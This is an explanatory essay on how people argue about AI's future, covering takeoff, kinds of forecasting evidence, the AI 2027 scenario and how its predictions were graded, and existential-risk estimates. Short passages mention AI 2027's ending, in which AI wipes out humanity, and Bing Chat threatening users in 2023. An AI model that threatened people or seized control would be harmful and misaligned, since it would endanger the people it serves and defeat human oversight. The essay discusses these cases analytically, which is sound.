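# Speculation and Evidence in the Public Debate About Where AI Is Heading

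## The kinds of evidence used in arguments about AI's future

The public debate about where artificial intelligence is heading concerns systems that nobody has built. People disagree about how soon AI will match humans at most intellectual work, how quickly it will then surpass them, and how dangerous that would be. Governments and companies have to act in the meantime. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this line as typical of a wider movement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according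 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. None of these people had a past case to consult, because no society has yet had machines that do research better than people.

### Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one years or decades, though writers draw the line in different places. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating by itself. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his 1965 claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an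 explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The Indian Express defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human involved. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, lists five types, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, notes that almost any technology in history would meet the broadest definition. It instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs.

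An intelligence explosion requires a loop in which each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next, with no extra staff or chips. If AI doubled the speed of research at a company and then gave no further help, the company would keep working at twice its old pace, which would be a large change but not an explosion. When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed this repeated speedup without arguing for it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the loop might produce an explosion under certain conditions, and he shows that growth toward a vertical line requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero.

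"It will explode" and "it will be ordinary" are both claims about the future that need support, although people ask for it less often with the second. In August 2026 The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* set OpenAI's Sam Altman, who believes AI already improves itself faster than people can keep up with, against Huang, who called such talk speculative and "made up". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument premise by premise: claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than science, extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity has no such proof.

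Andreessen has a point that much talk of superintelligent machines is speculation, if speculation means a claim about the future that no observation available now could count strongly for or against. But the prediction that AI will turn out like earlier technologies is also about a future no one has observed. It rests either on a comparison, which someone has to defend, or on the record so far. A clean record can be weak evidence. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected the warnings. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, accepts that he has to support his view. He makes a quantitative case, says he could be wrong, and asks for better data.

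### Eight kinds of support

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, sorted predictions by method: causal models, non-causal models such as trend lines, the "outside view" that reasons from a group of similar cases, philosophical argument, and the authority of experts or non-experts. Their scheme did not include measurements of AI at work, since empirical evidence was, in their words, "generally non-existent" in the field. AI companies now use AI to do AI research, and people can record that use, run tests on it and investigate it afterwards, so a current list has to include these kinds of evidence too.

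| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A starting situation and the writer's sense of what leads to what | One sequence of events | A dated step that fails to happen; a step that could not follow from the one before |
| Analogy | One past case, or a whole class of them | An expected outcome, or a rough frequency | A difference between the cases that matters to the outcome |
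| Expert judgment | The knowledge and intuition of people in the field | An opinion, often a date or a probability | The outcome; until then, a bad record on similar questions |
| Fitted model | Equations, with parameters that someone estimates from past data | A curve, or a condition under which something happens | Better estimates of the parameters; failure on data outside the fit |
| Trend extrapolation | Repeated measurements on one scale | A value at a later date | New measurements off the line |
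| Field data | Records of AI in real work | What happened, and how much of it | Errors in the records; another cause that accounts for the same figures |
| Controlled experiment | Comparable people or tasks, some of them with AI by random draw | The size of an effect under test conditions | A careful repeat with a different result |
| Case study | Documents, logs and witnesses from one real instance | An account of what caused what | A record that contradicts it; a rival account that fits better |

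The claim that AI will double the speed of AI research within a year can illustrate each kind of evidence on the list. Armstrong and Sotala advise reducing a prediction to something checkable before arguing about it, and this claim is too ambiguous to check as stated. "Speed" could mean experiments per week or the yearly improvement in finished models. "Double" could mean twice last year's pace, or twice the pace the same company would manage without AI. These measures can easily differ. A company that buys three times as many chips might move twice as fast as it did last year even if AI contributes nothing.

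On the stricter reading, the claim is that a year from now, a leading company will be improving its models twice as fast as it would if its staff had no AI. Nobody can observe how fast the same company would improve them without AI, so every kind of support for the claim depends on some estimate of that speed. The worked examples below show how each estimate is made, using invented numbers.

Some arguments about AI's future use a story to imagine how events might unfold. In one such story, AI agents take over most of the programming in spring. By autumn they run experiments overnight, and researchers spend their mornings choosing among the results. By winter the company has finished in six months the work it had planned for a year. Judging from the outline in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the widely read scenario AI 2027 has a similar chapter near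 its start, in which AI gets good enough at coding to automate its own research and within months generates the material to train its successors. A story can show steps that a numerical forecast leaves out, but it is hard to refute. Armstrong and Sotala class scenarios as conditional predictions, so if the agents never take over the programming, the rest of the story goes untested.

An argument by analogy needs a reference class, a set of past events that someone considers similar enough to a future event to estimate its chance. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, then narrows the group by age or type of car. For the doubling claim, the class might be tools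 that took over part of a researcher's job, such as programming languages or gene sequencers. If two of twenty such tools doubled the speed of their field within a year, the estimate would be 10%, but another analyst could pick a different twenty and get a different estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no choice of class is ever clearly correct, and that there is no usable class at all for human extinction through AI. A reference class is easier to find for the doubling claim than for extinction, because tools have sped up research before.

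Expert judgment would come from a survey asking researchers how likely a doubling is within the year. Armstrong and Sotala report that experts tend to do well when tasks repeat, when a problem can be broken into parts, and above all when feedback arrives quickly. Forecasts of human-level AI meet almost none of these conditions, and in their collection of 95 dated predictions, the experts contradicted one another and looked no different from the non-experts. A one-year question offers better conditions because the same people can learn the answer after a year and try again. The wording of the question also matters. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research *could* lead to an intelligence explosion, a claim that no later event could disprove.

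Staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them are also expert judgment, even though they look like measurements. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. These flaws didn't make the report's conclusion false, and METR agreed with it because of evidence that had appeared since.

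A fitted model can be used to check a claim that AI will double the speed of research. In a very simple model, *s* is the share of research time spent on tasks AI can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster AI makes them. Overall research then runs 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast as before. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, research runs about 2.2 times as fast, and the claim holds. If it makes 50% of the work ten times faster, the result is about 1.8. At 50%, even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The formula assumes that researchers do their tasks one after another and never change the mix of tasks, and either assumption could be wrong. Still, it shows that the share of work AI can speed up matters more to the claim than how impressive AI is on the tasks it does well.

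Extrapolating last year's progress in a straight line assumes that the pace will stay the same, so it cannot predict a doubling of speed. To predict that, a forecaster needs repeated measurements of the speed-up itself, often called uplift, meaning how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Suppose three quarterly measurements are 1.2, 1.35 and 1.5. If uplift keeps rising by 0.15 each quarter, it will reach 2.1 a year after the last measurement, but the same three points also fit a curve that levels off at 1.7.

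*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* notes that long data series are scarce because AI has no natural yardstick like temperature in climate science. Models also soon reach the top of a test, so researchers write a harder one, and the new scores cannot be compared with the old. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* focuses on this problem. Where a good series does exist, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They judge that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. A trend in AI uplift might fail if investors put in half as much money.

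Field data are records of AI in real work, as opposed to scores on prepared tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research. Several use such records, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs and what share of research spending goes to computing. The paper also suggests tracking how much less computation a fixed test score requires each year. If that requirement used to halve every twelve months and now halves every six, progress on this measure has doubled in speed. New staff, more chips for experiments or one lucky discovery could cause the same change as well as AI, which is why Chan and colleagues want the metrics read together.

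Only a controlled experiment directly measures how long comparable work takes without AI. Researchers of similar skill receive the same forty tasks, and the organizers randomly assign who may use AI on each task, then compare the times. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI under rules fixed in advance. If AI halves the time, the uplift on those tasks is two. But prepared tasks have clearer goals and require less coordination than real research, and the result depends on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks. An experiment this year also tests only this year's AI, so a claim about next year's AI still requires a trend or a model.

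A case study uses records and witnesses to trace what happened in one real instance and why. An investigator might pick a single advance, such as a method that cut the cost of training a model, and use messages, code history and interviews to learn who had the idea, which experiments AI agents ran, and where the project waited for chips or a manager's decision. The investigator might find that AI turned a six-month project into a three-month one, or that agents wrote every line of code but the project still had to wait for a training run that took as long as ever. Either finding would help explain a number that appears in field data without its causes. But a case study covers only one instance, and a company that selects the instance can pick one that makes it look good.

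### Three gaps in the evidence

"There is no evidence" can describe quite different situations, and the remedies differ.

No data can yet exist on some questions, such as how a system far beyond human ability behaves or whether a research loop keeps accelerating after people have left it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even indirect ways of gathering evidence typically require building powerful AI, which raises the risk if the risk is real. Scientists can sometimes estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. For example, nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that wiped out a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that AI lacks a physical system with a known relation between the cases people have seen and the case they fear.

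In other cases the data exist, but a company holds them. Most AI research happens inside a few firms, so outsiders struggle to judge its pace, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of what Anthropic holds, including its own tests of AI research skill and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The same problem arises with incidents. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. The material for a case study existed, but nobody outside the company could write one. Giving outsiders access would help close this gap, whereas waiting would not. Chan and colleagues recommend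 that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

Some evidence is public, but informed people interpret it differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes growing but partial evidence on large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, with experts disagreeing about what current abilities imply. Data relevant to the doubling claim are also open to interpretation. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of the new code at Google. People who think programming was what held research back see this as a large speed-up, while those who think the constraint was chips or good ideas believe it only makes writing code easier. Recording how long projects take from first idea to finished result might settle this disagreement in a way that publishing the percentage every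 month would not, because the two groups would expect different project times.

Private data can be ambiguous too. When METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret the data they had seen. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Full publication would have let outsiders check METR's work, but it would not have settled which interpretation was right.

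## Why public argument about AI relies on stories

Few people who argue about AI's future have seen a company's internal records or worked through a growth model. Most have heard stories, such as one in which machines improve themselves until nobody can control them, or one in which the investment boom collapses and life goes on as before. Stories are easier to remember than numbers, but people also believe them for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are.

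### How detail makes a story convincing

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented one of these reasons in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had joined antinuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer, which 85% of the students chose, cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone.

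Some critics reply that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain that way. At a forecasting congress in 1982, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A separate group gave an average chance of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. No one saw both questions, so no one could have read one as excluding the other. The invasion gave a reason for the break, and that made the more demanding prediction seem more than three times as likely.

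Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. In a question about a health survey, 65% of people made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description. A reader of an AI scenario can similarly imagine 100 futures and ask how many contain the first step, then how many of those contain the second.

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a story relates to readers' beliefs. In one experiment, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall, then rated how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Part of the link may exist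 because people who already agree with a story are more easily absorbed in it. Still, if the result also holds for AI scenarios, an opening note that the events are only one possibility will probably do less to limit a scenario's effect on readers' beliefs than its writers hope.

### The arithmetic of a ten-step story

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Although each step is likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

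This calculation can also mislead, because it is correct only if each 80% assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. If a forecaster judges every step separately and then multiplies, the answer will be too low whenever the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success, and a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 35% chance. Each step judged alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is about 45%, because they all depend on how easy AI research is to automate.

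The election forecaster Nate Silver gave a well-known example of the danger in August 2015. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, assumed roughly even odds at each, and put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his odds at the fourth should rise.

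An ending can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If five unrelated stories share an ending and each has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is about 44%. This calculation holds only if the stories are independent. Five stories that all begin with AI taking over programming will all be wrong if it doesn't. So judging AI 2027 very unlikely as written doesn't settle how likely its ending is.

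### How Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and Scott Alexander, a blogger. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. During 2027 its systems automate programming, then research, and by the end of the year they far exceed human ability. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control. US Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in May 2025 when he discussed the AI race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article.

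Kokotajlo had already published a forecast in 2021, a blog post about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate but also lists its misses. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. The praise comes from Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

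Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as drawing on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. The team wrote forward from the present one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It also published research supplements on computing power, when AI would match the best programmers, the speed of takeoff, the goals AI might acquire, and security. Many of the story's dates, benchmark scores and revenue figures come from this research. The characters' decisions come from the war games and the team's judgment. One of those decisions, a committee vote on whether to slow down, determines which of the two endings follows and could not have come from a growth model.

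*A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), by a blogger who writes as titotal, criticized the quantitative part too, arguing that the data gave its equations little support. One version of the timelines model assumes that the length of task AI can do keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months. The curve therefore becomes vertical within four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. Other curves fit the past about as well without becoming vertical, and titotal found the reasons for preferring this one weak. The objection is serious for the dates, though it doesn't affect the order of events. The AI 2027 team has since built a new model.

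Lifland does not claim that the story as a whole is likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he explains that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, and that the team aimed for as much plausibility as its chosen level of detail allowed. When the writing began, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to prove too early as too late. By publication it was faster than the authors' medians. Lifland thinks specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each one is improbable. "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy" (October 2025), a post by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit the authors work for, calls for people to stress-test policy proposals against concrete scenarios. A scenario can be useful for this even if it is unlikely.

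### Grading the scenario against 2025

Detail also lets other people check a story's predictions. The AI Futures Project checked its own in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and the group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

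| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Growth in computing power | Steady growth, with larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no much larger single run |
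| AI's effect on the speed of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind pace |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group got 65% by averaging by category, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, would not dominate the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and in a later note the group put the figure at "more like 75%". The graph the group originally shared contained an error, so the pace for the length of programming task that AI can complete was either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction.

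In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders explained that the low score for research speed reflected a lower starting estimate more than slow growth. The team had reduced its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was close to what it had originally assumed for the start.

AI Futures Project calculated new dates by lengthening the story's timeline to match the slower pace. The story's takeoff begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, 21 months become about 32, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Once the group allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The method assumes that a rate measured on products and revenue in 2025 also applies to later steps nobody has yet seen, such as AI running its own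 research.

Even a good grade for 2025 would only modestly support the rest of the story. The early chapters describe better chatbots and richer companies, which many people expected. Some of their claims could hardly have turned out false. The team graded the claim that coding and research agents were "beginning to transform their professions" as fairly accurate, and it admits that its passage on how companies train models was already true at publication. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can check the scenario's claims about whether AI shares human goals the way they can check a test score.

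Benchmark scores also don't necessarily favor one account over another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks will rise slowly, or because they think benchmarks reveal little about the real goal. The second kind of skeptic would have passed a 2025 test just as well as Kokotajlo. Scoring rival forecasts side by side would be more informative, and a separate survey allows a limited comparison. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, and their forecast of the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Overestimating that benchmark was therefore a common mistake and is little evidence about this scenario in particular.

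The team has since changed its dates again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI was handling longer programming tasks sooner than they had expected. On 10 November, AI Futures Project published a further update under the heading "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

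According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the group's forecasters now think AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The largest single reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing most of the gain. The group writes that if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. This compares only one quantity and depends on one contested estimate, so it doesn't replace the 65% as a grade for the whole scenario. Mowshowitz thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%, and he worries that people are starting to treat a possibility as the default. A median that moves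 three years largely because of one report had little evidence behind it, even though forecasters should update when evidence arrives.

### Reassuring stories

HotNews.ro quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI hype, who called AI 2027 a work of fiction. The same is true of any scenario whose events have not happened yet, including the reassuring ones, and readers should check the numbers in those just as closely and expect them to include dates.

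The claim that AI is a bubble is a reason to expect little from AI only if investors have paid too much, they realize it, money for chips then dries up, and progress stalls as a result. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole story has a 41% chance of being true. The last step is the weakest. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value, yet internet use kept growing every year. A crash could well slow AI development, which depends more heavily on spending than websites did, but it would not show that the technology had reached its limits.

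Warnings about AI are also compared to those about Y2K. In the late 1990s experts warned that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, and very little went wrong. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, so the quiet New Year could mean that the warnings were exaggerated or that people acted on them. Places that prepared less also had few failures, which suggests the warnings were exaggerated. The comparison is weak evidence about AI either way, because programmers knew exactly what the Y2K fault was, when it would occur and how to fix it.

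Narayanan and Kapoor make a much more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that hospitals, courts and firms take decades to reorganize around a new method, as factories did with electricity. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted by HotNews.ro, also expects "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay change. This argument is persuasive about the economy but less so about AI companies, which can adopt a new tool in days and don't need a hospital's approval to do AI research with it. A fast research loop is therefore still possible even if the argument is right about most workplaces. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article on their common ground.

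Some skeptics do commit to dates. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a direct answer to Kokotajlo's team, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The bubble and Y2K stories usually have no such deadline. But people could still dispute the outcome unless they agree in advance whether a twofold speed-up in research counts as meaningful, and whether AI agents breaking into a company counts as scary.

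### What the storytellers stand to gain

Stories about AI have been tied to money from the start. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) notes that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for research funding. By 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was complaining that newspapers announced daily that computers would soon take people's jobs. Rehak suggests that business motives may help explain why human-level AI gets so much attention, but his essay is a critique and doesn't measure those motives. He also promotes his own story, in which AI is a tool that people direct. His confident claim that every existing system is built for a narrow domain now looks outdated.

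A company that needs billions of dollars for chips benefits when investors believe its product will soon do most office work. Company leaders also announce goals that are easy to mistake for forecasts. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might completely fail to meet that goal. Warnings can also benefit large companies, since strict rules tend to burden small competitors more. Nvidia's Huang, who dismisses talk of self-improving AI, would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he would benefit if AI turned out to be both powerful and safe.

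It is hard to hold a company to a vague prediction. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. But it had to make the prediction more precise before anyone could test it, and it gives the precise version about a 6% chance of coming true.

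Campaigners and forecasters need attention and donations. AI Futures Project accepts donations and offers to run its war game for other organizations. One team member also works for a venture firm that, according to Astral Codex Ten, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics could therefore accuse the group of profiting from fear of AI or from the success of AI.

Journalists need a clear change to report. In early 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction", and HotNews.ro reported that the expert, Kokotajlo, had changed his mind and now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that such articles contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 at that point, and 2027 was the date in a scenario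 that was already faster than his median when it was published. Readers who took the headline as a retreat would have been surprised again in April, and more so in November.

Motives like these are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't determine whether a claim is true. Huang could be right about self-improvement and still profit from saying so. Kokotajlo takes a sensible approach to researchers at AI companies who keep insisting that automated research is close. He gives their claims some weight, but not much, because many other researchers disagree.

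### What people cite when they write to regulators

US agencies often ask for public comments before they act, and these comments show what support people offer when they argue about AI on the record. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the files in which ten federal agencies gathered responses to proposed rules or requests for information. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

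The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from links, footnotes and reference lists. When they checked its output against documents they had annotated by hand, roughly 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it had found between 81% and 90% of the citations in those documents. The team sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites, using fixed rules first, then a second AI model and manual coding for the difficult cases. They used a regression to adjust for the length of each comment, since longer comments cite more sources.

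A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies about 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times, while individuals cited the fewest. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little sign in these comments to support the worry that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material. But 38 organizations, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, accounted for more than half of the citations that commenters made to their own work.

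Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the commenter cited them. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Among the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that figure will probably rise as the newer ones pass review. Because the field moves fast, a rule against unreviewed work would exclude much of the latest evidence, but allowing it means that regulators receive many findings that no independent reviewer has checked.

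Counting citations is a limited way to judge evidence. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, so a paper cited in order to attack it counts the same as one cited in support. Websites were the largest category of source, and a website can hold a technical report or a press release. A company that describes an accident with its own product but cites nothing scores zero, though a regulator might learn more from that account than from twenty references. Four fifths of the short comments the team removed came from individuals, so personal stories are largely missing from the data. The dockets also cover AI policy in general, including copyright, so they can't show what people rely on when they argue about takeoff.

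The paper contrasts businesses' few citations with their calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and suggests that those calls may be a delaying tactic. Its data can't establish this, because the number of citations in a comment doesn't show why a company wrote it. Casper and colleagues have made the same charge on other grounds. The study also didn't measure whether any citation changed a regulator's mind.

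## Putting probabilities on events without precedent

Many people in the AI debate also put a number on the chance that AI will kill everyone. Lina Khan gave 15% while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and described her view as optimistic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give these estimates no weight. They say that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a record of good judgment. They think all three fail for extinction through AI, though they don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event.

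### What past cases and theory can supply

Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class of similar past events. The choice of class matters little for car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might shift by 20% from one data set to another, which is good enough for setting premiums. Choosing a class is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which occur at different frequencies.

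To estimate the probability of human extinction through AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. These classes suggest very different probabilities. Nearly every species that ever lived has died out, whereas no technology has yet ended humanity, though nobody would be alive to observe it if one had. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that none of these classes contains information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

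Even with plenty of data, estimates for unprecedented events can be unreliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of attacks falls in a regular pattern as the death toll rises, and extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal tells readers not to take the figure seriously. The pattern holds as death tolls grow a thousandfold, but the estimate assumes that it continues while they grow another ten-millionfold. If the number of attacks falls slightly faster beyond the data, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

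Asteroids are an exception, because physics lets scientists extrapolate from the small impacts people have observed to the large one they fear. Scientists use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Attempts to do something similar for AI assume a figure for the human brain's computing power, then assume that human-level AI would need about as much. Even if both assumptions were right, they would help estimate when such AI might exist, but not whether people could control it.

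The asteroid figure is also easier to interpret because it excludes human efforts to prevent an impact. A reader who commented on the essay noted that the chance of an impact falls if the estimate includes our efforts to deflect the asteroid, and that it would be absurd to conclude from the lower figure that nobody needs to prepare. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction through AI at 3% may or may not be assuming that companies and governments will work hard on safety. There is no obvious way to exclude that work from the estimate, since a company has to make its AI controllable to some extent just to sell it.

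### What 169 forecasters said in 2022

Without data or theory, forecasters rely on judgment. The most elaborate attempt to collect their judgments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics.

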